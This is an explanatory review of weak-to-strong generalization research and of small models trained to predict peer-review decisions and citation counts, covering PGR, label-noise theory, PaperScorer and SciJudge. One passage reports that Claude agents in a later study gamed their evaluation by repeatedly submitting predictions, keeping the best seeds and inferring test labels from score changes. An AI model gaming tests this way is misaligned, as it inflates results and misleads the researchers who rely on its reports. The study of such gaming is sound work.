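Random errors cancel when a model learns from many labels, but a supervisor can also be wrong because the task is too hard for it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this second problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Training on human feedback works when people can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a model more capable than any programmer writes a million lines of code, people can't reliably tell whether it is safe to run, and their labels will contain mistakes.

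The researchers had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one as the student. They hoped the large model would already have most of the relevant knowledge from its training on text. For instance, a model that can write complicated code may already represent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to show the student which question to answer, and some could be wrong without doing much harm.

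### The experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models. They first trained a small model on correct labels for half of the data, and had it label the other half. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. This third score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

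PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 50 percent. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

The PGR is unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 78 and the ceiling is 80, a chance difference of one point in the student's score changes the PGR by 50 percentage points. Random errors in the test labels affect the PGR less than they affect accuracy. If these errors are independent of the models' errors and equally common in both directions, an error rate of p shrinks the PGR's numerator and denominator by the same factor, 1 − 2p, which cancels.

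The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, with yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | An extra term in the loss that rewards confidence |
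| Chess puzzles, where the model predicts the best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

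The weakest results were in reward modelling, the task most like reviewing. In chess, some student models that learned from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models did without any training on the puzzles.

The confidence term mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own current opinion. The student trains towards

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict, rounded to 0 or 1.

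Suppose the supervisor gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.7, but this target pulls it down slightly, making it a little more confident in its own answer. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student first learned the task from the supervisor's labels.

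With the extra term, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but smaller students did slightly worse. The method sets the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counts as positive, which suits datasets with equal numbers of both answers. A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers would need a different cut-off.

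### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

More data nearly always helps when label errors are random, but it can hurt when the labels come from a weaker model. The weaker model repeats the same mistakes on the same kinds of input, so the student learns them as part of the pattern. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly would imitate its supervisor and have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

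They saw signs of this in practice. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The fall can't have come from memorising individual labels, since no label had yet come up twice. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels.

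Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty fitting another model's errors when training data is limited.

That may not be true of human errors. The researchers name two differences between their experiment and people supervising more capable models, and both could make the results look too good. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they are trained on human writing. The student models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models. This concern already applies to review models, since a language model trained on many public reviews can probably imitate a reviewer's habits quite easily.

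The second difference is that the students' earlier training data probably included many of the test tasks, for example as science questions on internet forums. That data would not include knowledge beyond the human level, and labels might not elicit such knowledge as easily. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a much better vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student did considerably better than AlexNet.

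### Later tests

The percentages describe models from 2023. The basic effect has held up since then, but the methods for strengthening it have been less dependable.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence term gave better results than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, because Burns and colleagues also found little benefit for models of about this size. Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's labels didn't consistently improve results either.

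Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, repeated the exercise with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and their best PGR was 23 percent. The team then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, the agents had a method with a PGR of 97 percent.

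That figure is hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their test results. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score went up. The best method did transfer to datasets on mathematics and coding, while another transferred only to mathematics.

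One of the agents' other methods resembles Dawid and Skene's algorithm. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to mislabel each item, given features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the untrained student's prediction matches the supervisor's label. It combines this estimate with the untrained student's prediction to get a probability for each true label, trains the student on those probabilities, and repeats the process. The PGR was 78 percent in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the untrained model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels, though they had only tried one simple way of eliciting them. A method like this can't do much for a review model whose judgement of a paper before training is close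 to a guess.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Removing doubtful labels has had mixed results. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 percent, presumably because the student lost too many good examples. EleutherAI removed the tenth of the labels that fitted worst with the student's internal representation of the data, and got worse results than with no filtering.

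Wen and colleagues' agents had more success with a similar idea. Their filter kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched those of similar examples, and reached a PGR of 75 percent, although the doubts about test scores apply here too. *Trust Functions* (2026) also proposes choosing which labels to trust, because students trained on weak labels still perform worse than students trained on correct ones.

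In peer review, filtering by agreement can reinforce a bias that reviewers share, as can relabelling papers with a model's own verdicts. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumes clean data, although supervisors and unlabelled examples often have systematic biases.

A small set of correct labels may be more useful than a filter. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train simple linear classifiers on the large model's internal representations, and the classifiers averaged 72 percent accuracy on a selection of the language tasks. Accuracy rose to 78 percent when they fine-tuned the model on the supervisor's labels before training the classifiers. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. A trainer could try the same with reviews by fine-tuning a model on plentiful verdicts, then fitting a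 simple classifier to a smaller set of reliable ones.

### Correcting labels and covering new items

The proof for randomly flipped labels can't explain why a student improves on a supervisor that makes predictable mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer an explanation that also applies to the labelling functions used in data programming. A rule or model always gives the same input the same label, so its label for a given item is either always right or always wrong. The student can still correct some of the wrong labels and label items on which the supervisor abstained.

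Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving a large weight to those two words and none to any other. It will then repeat all the rule's mistakes and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

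A student that represents the meaning of a text, by contrast, gives similar answers to texts with similar meanings. Suppose the rule labels this review negative: "The villain is horrible and I loved every minute." Many paraphrases of the review contain "incredible" instead of "horrible", so the rule labels them correctly. If the student copied the mistake, it would have to get those paraphrases wrong too, which would add more to its training error than disagreeing with the one bad label.

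Lang and colleagues call this property expansion and measure it with a number, c. Take any sizeable group of correctly labelled items, and suppose it makes up a fraction u of all the correctly labelled ones. Its neighbours, such as paraphrases, must then make up more than c × u of the wrongly labelled items. Let α be the share of labels that are wrong within one class, such as the positive reviews. If the student always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels reasonably well, then

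student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c).

For example, suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 18 percent of all the labels, and c is 0.8. The student's error is at most 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.14, so it must be more accurate than its labels. If c were zero, the limit would be 0.38, so the result would not guarantee any improvement. A more general version of the result allows the student to treat some neighbours differently.

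The researchers tested this on real film reviews. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| | Rule's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where the rule abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones. Expansion was much weaker for the positive reviews (about 0.50, compared with 0.85), and the theory had not guaranteed an improvement there. The student also did far better than guessing on reviews that had no label. These results come from only one dataset and one crude rule, and the researchers could only approximate c because checking every possible group would take too long.

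The result explains why an end model in data programming can be worth training. Lang and colleagues observe that the original guarantee for data programming relied on the assumption that the item provides no information about the truth beyond what the merged label provides. Under that assumption, a model that reads the item could not improve on the merged label.

Both effects depend on which items are neighbours. If a company's labelling functions abstain on every change to its encryption code, and no labelled change resembles those changes, the end model has little information for judging them.

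### Misfit and gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a neater result for numerical scores. They define the misfit as the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's after training. Under ideal conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the errors are mean squared differences from the true scores. The more the student fails to reproduce its supervisor's scores, the more it improves on them.

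A small example shows how this works. Suppose two papers both deserve a 6, but the student can't tell them apart and must give them the same score. The supervisor gives them 7 and 4, so the student fits these scores best by giving both papers 5.5. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, and the misfit between the student's scores and the supervisor's is (1.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 2.25. The student's error is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor had given both papers a 7, the student would have copied that score, so there would be no misfit and the student would be no more accurate than the supervisor.

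The proof treats each set of scores as a point in space. The student can produce only some of these points, and training moves it to the one nearest the supervisor's scores. If the student can also produce the true scores, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

The proof needs three conditions. First, the student must be able to represent the true scores. Second, if the student can learn two scoring rules, it must also be able to learn any weighted average of them, which is the case if training changes only the model's last linear layer. Third, training must find the best possible fit. A student that gives random scores has a large misfit but no gain, because its disagreement comes from poor training. Charikar and colleagues show that small departures from the first and third conditions add only small error terms. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain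 in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. They also relax the second condition by combining several models, which adds an error that shrinks as the number of models grows.

Misfit is attractive as a measure because a trainer can calculate it without correct labels. But the first condition, that the model can represent the correct scores, is doubtful for a small review model. If a model can't follow a proof, it can't represent the score that the proof deserves, and some of its disagreement with expert reviewers will come from this limitation.

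Other theoretical work is less encouraging. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit the student's, and warns against training for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, more weakly labelled data does not keep bringing a model closer to the truth, because the bias in the labels remains.

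### Are human reviewers weak supervisors?

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the decisions of expert committees differs from Burns and colleagues' experiment, because the experts can check a proof or spot an unfair comparison and the model often can't. The model may still predict a paper's merit better than a single reviewer, but probably because training averages out the reviewers' individual errors. PaperScorer, which was trained on thousands of past decisions, also seems closer to a less capable student learning from capable but noisy supervisors.

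The performance gap recovered (PGR) can be misleading when the supervisors are more accurate than the model would be even with perfect labels. Suppose a committee's verdicts are right 84 percent of the time, a small model trained on perfect labels would reach 82 percent, and the same model trained on the committee's verdicts reaches 80 percent. The PGR is (80 − 84)/(82 − 84), or 200 percent, even though the model is less accurate than the committee.

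However, a supervisor can be stronger than the student in some respects and weaker in others. A reviewer may understand a proof better than a language model does, but the model has read more papers and may recognise that someone proved the same theorem in another field 20 years ago. Human supervision also varies, from a committee of specialists to one volunteer with little time. Training a frontier model on human verdicts could therefore be weak-to-strong generalisation for finding earlier work and ordinary noise reduction for borderline decisions.

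Several observations could help to separate the two explanations.

| Observation | If the model averages out noise | If the labels bring out knowledge it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any training on verdicts | Poor, even with a good prompt and a few examples | Fairly good once the prompt makes the task clear |
| Effect of many more single verdicts | Accuracy keeps rising towards a limit | Accuracy levels off early and may fall |
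| Effect of replacing each verdict with the majority of three | The same accuracy from fewer papers | Little change if the three reviewers share their errors |
| Effect of a larger student | Small, once the model can learn the pattern | Large, with fewer of the supervisors' mistakes copied |
| Verdicts on papers that nearly all reviewers misjudge | Repeats the mistake | Sometimes gets them right |

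The last row is the most informative, because averaging can't remove an error that reviewers share. A researcher could collect papers where several independent reviewers agreed and a failed replication or a newly discovered gap in a proof later showed they were wrong. These discoveries should date from after the model's training data ends, because otherwise that data may describe them.

The test also needs papers on which the reviewers agreed and were right. Suppose the model disagrees with 30 percent of the mistaken verdicts. If it also disagrees with 30 percent of the correct ones, its disagreement doesn't help identify the reviewers' mistakes. If it disagrees with only 5 percent of the correct ones, it is probably detecting something the reviewers missed.

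The other rows are easier to test but less conclusive. A larger model may have more knowledge of its own and also be better at learning the reviewers' shared pattern. Both explanations can also be true of the same model, perhaps for different parts of a review. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that the models already had much of the knowledge. The equivalent test for a review model needs few resources, and researchers could run it before they train anything.

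### A judge with 125 million parameters

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) reports an experiment in which greater knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Tao and Li used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and a crowd worker had chosen the better answer in each pair. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on some of these choices and had it choose between the answers in the remaining pairs. Then they trained larger models to write answers, using either the small model's choices or the human choices for those same remaining pairs. A separate reward model scored the larger models' answers.

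| Model that learned to write answers | Score with the small model's choices | Score with the human choices |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.90 | 7.19 |

The small model's choices gave slightly better results every time. A plausible reason is that it learned what the crowd workers' choices had in common and applied it more consistently than they did. A model of this size is unlikely to know more than people do about which answers are helpful. When Tao and Li examined cases where the small model and the crowd worker disagreed, the model had picked the better answer in nearly half.

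They also varied the judge. For the 1.3-billion-parameter writer, a judge with 1.3 billion parameters led to a score of 4.78 and one with 8 billion to 4.91, so the judge's size hardly mattered. If the gain came from the judge's own knowledge, the larger judges should have had a clear advantage. GPT-4, which judged the answers from a prompt without training on the task, led to a score of 4.52, lower than the score with any of the trained judges.

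The evidence has some weaknesses. The reward model's scores are only a substitute for human opinion, and GPT-4 rated the two kinds of training about equal when it compared the finished systems on 100 prompts. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it had no chance to learn the crowd workers' particular tastes. Crowd workers choosing between short chatbot answers are probably noisier than experts reviewing a paper in their own field, so a small model may gain less from smoothing the experts' verdicts.

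### Weak models as critics

A supervisor who can't reach a reliable verdict may still offer useful criticism. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know whether a proof is correct might notice that it never deals with the case where a variable is zero. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this form of supervision with language models. A strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it.

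The table shows the percentage of questions the strong model got right. "Best of 16" counts a question as correct if any of 16 attempts was right, so reaching that score in practice would require someone who can recognise the right answer.

| Test | One attempt, no critic | One attempt, weak critic | Best of 16, no critic | Best of 16, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
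| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

In the mathematics test, the critic solved only 40 percent of the problems on its first attempt, and it still seemed to help a model that solved over 70 percent. But the test has 60 problems, so the gain on a single attempt was two more correct answers.

A critic also gives the strong model a second try, which could help whatever the critic wrote. We can partly check this with Jin and colleagues' other results. They reran the best-of-16 test using critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one, wherever such a critique existed. On IFEval the score was still 88.0 percent, so most of the improvement there may come from the chance to revise. On GPQA Diamond the score fell to 83.3 percent, slightly below the score with no critic,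 while critiques that had previously corrected a wrong answer raised it to 92.4 percent, so the content of the criticism clearly mattered more for these science questions.

The researchers then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already received the critique, so that it would no longer need a critic. They report that it improved over successive rounds of training. Written reviews could likewise be valuable training data, even where the reviewers' verdicts are unreliable. But a trainer would first have to remove bad criticism. Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, which is easy to check for a mathematics problem with a known solution. A reviewer's comment on a research paper has no known correct answer to check against, so a trainer would need another way to separate useful criticism from misleading criticism.

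## Models trained to predict human verdicts

A researcher can train a small model on some past human verdicts, hold back the rest, and check whether it predicts those better than a frontier model with no training on the task. Three projects made this comparison in 2026, using decisions on papers, citation counts and expert ratings of arguments. The specialised model did better on decisions about familiar kinds of paper, about equally well on citations and worse on arguments. These results measure agreement with human verdicts, which can differ from accuracy.

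### How PaperScorer learned from decisions

For PaperScorer, Konan and colleagues built two datasets, each with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. One has 24,888 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2026, excluding 2024 because only the final versions of that year's accepted papers are public, and these have author names and a slightly different layout. The researchers deleted the names and blanked out the same regions of the page, but a model given page images still did suspiciously well. The introductions of accepted papers started at a different height, which was probably enough for the model to identify them.

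Earlier datasets had cruder versions of this problem. In one from the AI Scientist, a project to automate research, author names appeared in every accepted paper and in 0.6 percent of rejected ones, so a model could score almost perfectly by checking for names.

The other dataset has 83,656 machine-learning preprints from arXiv. A paper that uses a conference's template counts as accepted if its title appears in the proceedings and as rejected otherwise. Konan and colleagues rebuilt every paper from its source files in the anonymous format used for review, so that accepted and rejected papers have the same layout.

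They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One reads the extracted text and the other looks at screenshots of the pages. They chose this model because its release probably came before ICLR announced its 2025 decisions, so it should not have seen them. The model's only task is to produce the verdict, and the loss for each paper is

−ln P(correct verdict).

A model that gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The loss is 1.20 at a probability of 0.3 and 3.0 at 0.05, so it is highest when the model is confidently wrong.

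When the text version was trained on the natural mix of mostly rejected papers, its recall on ICLR was 34.5 percentage points higher for rejections than for acceptances. Training on balanced data reduced the gap to 6.6 points.

### The lead on familiar papers

Konan and colleagues tested the models on held-out papers from recent years, again with equal numbers of each decision. The PaperScorer rows below are for the version that takes page images as input.

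| Model | ICLR accuracy (%) | ICLR AUC | arXiv accuracy (%) | arXiv AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, page images | 65.6 | 0.672 | 62.4 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, page images | 65.1 | 0.690 | 68.5 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.5, page images | 63.4 | 0.692 | 68.3 | 0.743 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent with text and images | 61.2 | 0.711 | 60.7 | 0.739 |
| DeepReview, 14 billion parameters, trained on reviews | 64.9 | 0.667 | 61.6 | 0.699 |
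| PaperScorer trained on ICLR | 68.3 | 0.736 | 64.2 | 0.719 |
| PaperScorer trained on arXiv | 60.7 | 0.653 | 77.5 | 0.843 |

When training and test papers came from the same source, PaperScorer beat the best frontier model by 2.7 points on ICLR and by 9.0 on arXiv. The arXiv lead is too large to be due to chance. The ICLR lead is less certain, because the reported significance tests include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but not Gemini 3 Flash, the best frontier model there. PaperScorer led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 points on the papers both judged, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 7.3. If the comparison with Gemini 3 Flash is about as uncertain, the interval around 2.7 would be roughly −0.8 to 6.2.

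The frontier models were also better at ranking papers than at deciding which to accept. Claude had the highest AUC of any frontier model on ICLR, but it accepted only 27 percent of a set in which half the papers had actually been accepted. Konan and colleagues tuned the baselines' cut-offs on a small sample where this helped, but some verdicts remained lopsided. A rough calculation, which assumes that the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow two bell curves of equal width, suggests that an AUC of 0.711 allows about 65 percent accuracy with the best cut-off and PaperScorer's 0.736 allows about 67 percent. PaperScorer would then lead by only about 2 points on ICLR, though the same calculation leaves it well ahead on arXiv.

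Memory of the outcomes does not seem to have helped the frontier models much. GPT-5.5 claimed to remember the outcome of many test papers, but its predictions were correct for 58 percent of the ICLR papers it recognised and 65 percent of those it did not.

A more important difference is that PaperScorer was trained on about 21,000 ICLR decisions, while the frontier models were only prompted. Adding examples to the prompt may not make up for this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the prompt included one accepted and one rejected paper. Nobody fine-tuned a frontier model on the same decisions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of specialised training from the benefit of using a particular small model.

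### Length, looks and content

Simple counts partly predict the verdicts. Konan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. The features were counts such as the number of words, figure references and mentions of "ablation" (an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes). The model scored 61.1 percent on ICLR and 62.5 percent on arXiv. Guessing would score 50, so counts alone gave about three fifths of PaperScorer's improvement over guessing on ICLR and a little under half on arXiv. Paper length had the largest weight in both cases.

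This doesn't show that PaperScorer counts words, but a long paper with many figures may be the work of a more experienced team, and a model can learn that association without judging the argument. The regression came close to GPT-5.5 on ICLR, which suggests that the frontier models were not using such associations very well.

The appearance of a paper also matters. PaperScorer scored 2.3 points higher on ICLR and 3.3 higher on arXiv when given page images instead of text. The researchers also shrank ten pages into a single picture. An untrained version of the model could transcribe about 80 percent of the text from full-size pages but only 30 percent from the small picture. A model trained on such pictures still scored 66.1 percent on ICLR. The researchers suspect that the model's predictions depend largely on a paper's overall look, although some of the text was still readable.

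Model size made little difference on ICLR, where versions with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters scored within about 2 points of the 7-billion one. More data helped on arXiv, where training on 3.4 times as many papers raised the image version's score from 71.5 to 77.5 percent. Both results are what one would expect if the model is learning a noisy pattern from many decisions rather than drawing on knowledge it already had.

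PaperScorer's acceptance score may measure more than the committee's habits. For 678 ICLR papers from 2025, its correlation with later citations was about 0.25, compared with 0.26 for the human reviewers' scores. Both correlations are weak, and acceptance itself may bring a paper more readers and therefore more citations.

### Borderline papers and confidence

Accuracy varied greatly with reviewers' ratings. PaperScorer did well on the lowest-rated and highest-rated papers, but all the models were close to guessing on those in the middle, where committees are also unreliable. The frontier models recognised the weakest papers but did poorly on the highest-rated ones, so PaperScorer's advantage came mainly from the highest-rated papers.

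Its confidence helps to identify the easier cases. Konan and colleagues adjusted the scores so that, for example, about 70 percent of verdicts with a stated confidence of 70 percent would be right. Let ℓ be the logarithm of P(Accept)/P(Reject), and let π be the share of papers that the conference accepts. The adjusted probability of acceptance is

p = σ(ℓ/τ + ln(π/(1 − π))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns log-odds back into a probability. The number τ comes from validation data, and a value above 1 makes the model less confident. For ICLR it was 1.25. A paper with a raw acceptance probability of 80 percent has ℓ = 1.39. In a balanced set its adjusted probability is 75 percent. At a conference that accepts 31 percent of submissions it falls to 58 percent, because a randomly chosen paper is less likely to get in.

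After this adjustment, PaperScorer was at least 70 percent confident about roughly a third of the ICLR papers, and it was right about nearly 80 percent of them. On arXiv, it was that confident about more than half the papers, with about 85 percent accuracy. The results were less impressive at ICLR's real acceptance rate, where most papers are rejected. At that rate, 82 percent of PaperScorer's "reject" verdicts were right, but only 47 percent of its "accept" verdicts were.

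### New years and unfamiliar sources

PaperScorer's advantage nearly disappears when it is tested on papers from a later year than its training data, which is how a conference would use a review model. The image version scored 70.9 percent on ICLR papers from 2025 and 66.5 percent on those from 2026, even though its training data included other papers from 2026. When trained only on earlier years, it scored 62.6 percent on the 2026 papers.

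GPT-5.5 scored 61 percent on the 2025 ICLR papers and 65 percent on the 2026 ones, although Konan and colleagues describe the decline as common to all the systems, including the frontier models. On the newest papers, PaperScorer led GPT-5.5 by only 1 or 2 points after training on papers from the same year, and trailed it by about as much without them. Either difference could be due to chance. Even if the lead is real, it is of little use to a chair, because it depends on training on decisions the chair has not yet made.

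ICLR 2026 was unusual because the conference cut short the discussion between authors and reviewers, and reviewers could not raise their scores afterwards. The average ratings of accepted and rejected papers were 1.44 points apart, the smallest gap in the dataset. Decisions in a more typical year might be easier to predict from earlier years, though the committee's standards would still change.

PaperScorer also did poorly on papers from the source it wasn't trained on. The version trained on arXiv scored 60.7 percent on ICLR, behind both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The ICLR version scored 64.2 percent on arXiv, about 4 points behind both. It found only half of the accepted papers there, so it may have tended to reject unfamiliar papers. Moving the cut-off raised recall on accepted papers above 88 percent but lowered it to under 40 percent on rejected ones, so the ranking itself had become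 worse.

A frontier model with a generic prompt is not specialised to one source of papers. It was less accurate than PaperScorer on papers like those PaperScorer was trained on, but more accurate on papers from other sources.

### Do revised papers give away the decision?

The arXiv result has a possible flaw that anonymising the papers can't remove. Researchers often upload a new version of an accepted paper after review, with clearer explanations and the experiments that reviewers asked for. Konan and colleagues note that the accepted arXiv papers they used include such versions. Converting a revised paper to the anonymous format hides the names and restores the old layout but keeps the improvements. The model may therefore be detecting changes that followed acceptance as well as qualities that led to it.

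Several results are consistent with a leak of this kind:

- With about 25,000 papers in each dataset, the arXiv version had an AUC of 0.825 on its own source, compared with 0.736 for the ICLR version, although the arXiv labels are noisier.
- The ICLR version scored 73.9 percent on 105 ICLR papers taken from arXiv, compared with 68.3 percent on the conference's own copies. With so few papers, this difference could be chance.
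- On papers for AAAI, another large conference, PaperScorer was right about 90 percent of the time while both frontier models were close to guessing. The accepted and rejected papers were equally long, so length doesn't explain it.

Scores may also be higher on arXiv because papers that never reached a conference include many weak ones, which would make the task easier for any model. The large frontier models did score higher on arXiv than on ICLR, and they had no training data from which to learn how authors revise accepted papers. But a leak would show up in the extra gain from training on arXiv. Testing the model only on versions that authors uploaded before the decision would be a simple way to check.

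The ICLR papers have a milder form of the same problem because they are the latest anonymous versions, which authors may have revised in response to reviews. Authors with encouraging scores have more reason to work on a revision, so even the 68.3 percent does not quite measure prediction from the paper as first submitted.

### Why 81.8 percent may not be better than 68.3

*ReviewerToo* (2025) prompts a general-purpose model to review papers and reports 81.8 percent accuracy on ICLR decisions. This doesn't show that it is better than PaperScorer, because the two systems judged different sets of papers.

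The mix of decisions changes what an accuracy figure means. Always answering "reject" scores 50 percent on PaperScorer's balanced set and 68.7 percent at ICLR's real acceptance rate. PaperScorer itself scored 65.6 percent on a set with the real rate, so it did worse than a program that rejected everything. (Its cut-off was set to treat both decisions equally.)

The same problem affects one of Konan and colleagues' applications. They gave PaperScorer's verdict and confidence to a Claude agent that was reviewing 500 ICLR papers, 30 percent of which had been accepted. The agent's accuracy rose from 63.0 to 70.6 percent, but rejecting all 500 papers would have been 70 percent accurate.

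Accuracy also depends on how difficult the test papers are. PaperScorer's accuracy ranges from near 50 percent on middling papers to nearly 80 percent on those where it is most confident, so a test set with fewer borderline papers would raise its accuracy without any change to the model. ReviewerToo's figure is even slightly above the rough ceiling of 80.2 percent for balanced ICLR papers. Both systems would have to be tested on the same papers to show which predicts decisions better.

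### Learning from citations

Citations are another kind of human verdict, and far more plentiful than reviews. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers, matched by subfield and approximate publication date. Their model, SciJudge, reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out some reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The researchers describe this as learning from community feedback, since the labels come from what thousands of authors chose to cite.

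The model was trained by reinforcement learning. It makes eight attempts at each pair and receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If six of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

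The version with 30 billion parameters judged 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs correctly, and GPT-5.4 judged 81.6 percent correctly. This 11-pair difference is close to a tie, because a score of 82.7 percent on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.2 points. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, which supplied only a tenth of the training pairs (physics supplied 83 percent).

The scoring rule makes the comparison harder to interpret. To allow for models' preference for the first option, Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Suppose one model is right in both orders on 80 of 100 pairs and wrong in both on the other 20. A second model is right in both orders on 78, wrong in both on 2, and changes its answer with the order on the other 20. Under this rule, the first scores 80% and the second 78%. If each answer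 counted separately, the first would still score 80%, but the second would score 88%. A small lead may therefore reflect consistency more than accuracy in predicting which papers people cite.

A majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the more-cited paper 84.4 percent of the time. The test seems to have presented each pair of papers in a single random order, which makes it easier, so the result doesn't prove that the three models together were better than SciJudge.

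An earlier version of the paper reported 80.6 percent for the 30-billion-parameter model and 75.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, the best frontier model in that comparison. The lead has since shrunk from almost 5 points to 1, probably largely because a newer model was added, though the test set has also changed.

### Later papers and other fields

SciJudge's training pairs stop at the end of 2024. Tong and colleagues tested it on 904 pairs from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. On the 194 pairs published after the release of the untrained 30-billion-parameter model, training raised accuracy from 69.6 to 81.4 percent. The model could not have memorised how these papers were received, so the gain is good evidence that it learned something that lasts for at least a year.

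The tests on later years, unfamiliar fields and other measures of success compare SciJudge only with its own untrained versions, so they don't show whether it beats a frontier model on new papers. The earlier version of the paper allows a partial check for unfamiliar fields. The researchers trained some models only on computer science and tested them on the same pairs as Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the percentage correct.

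| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.0 | 72.6 | 76.5 |
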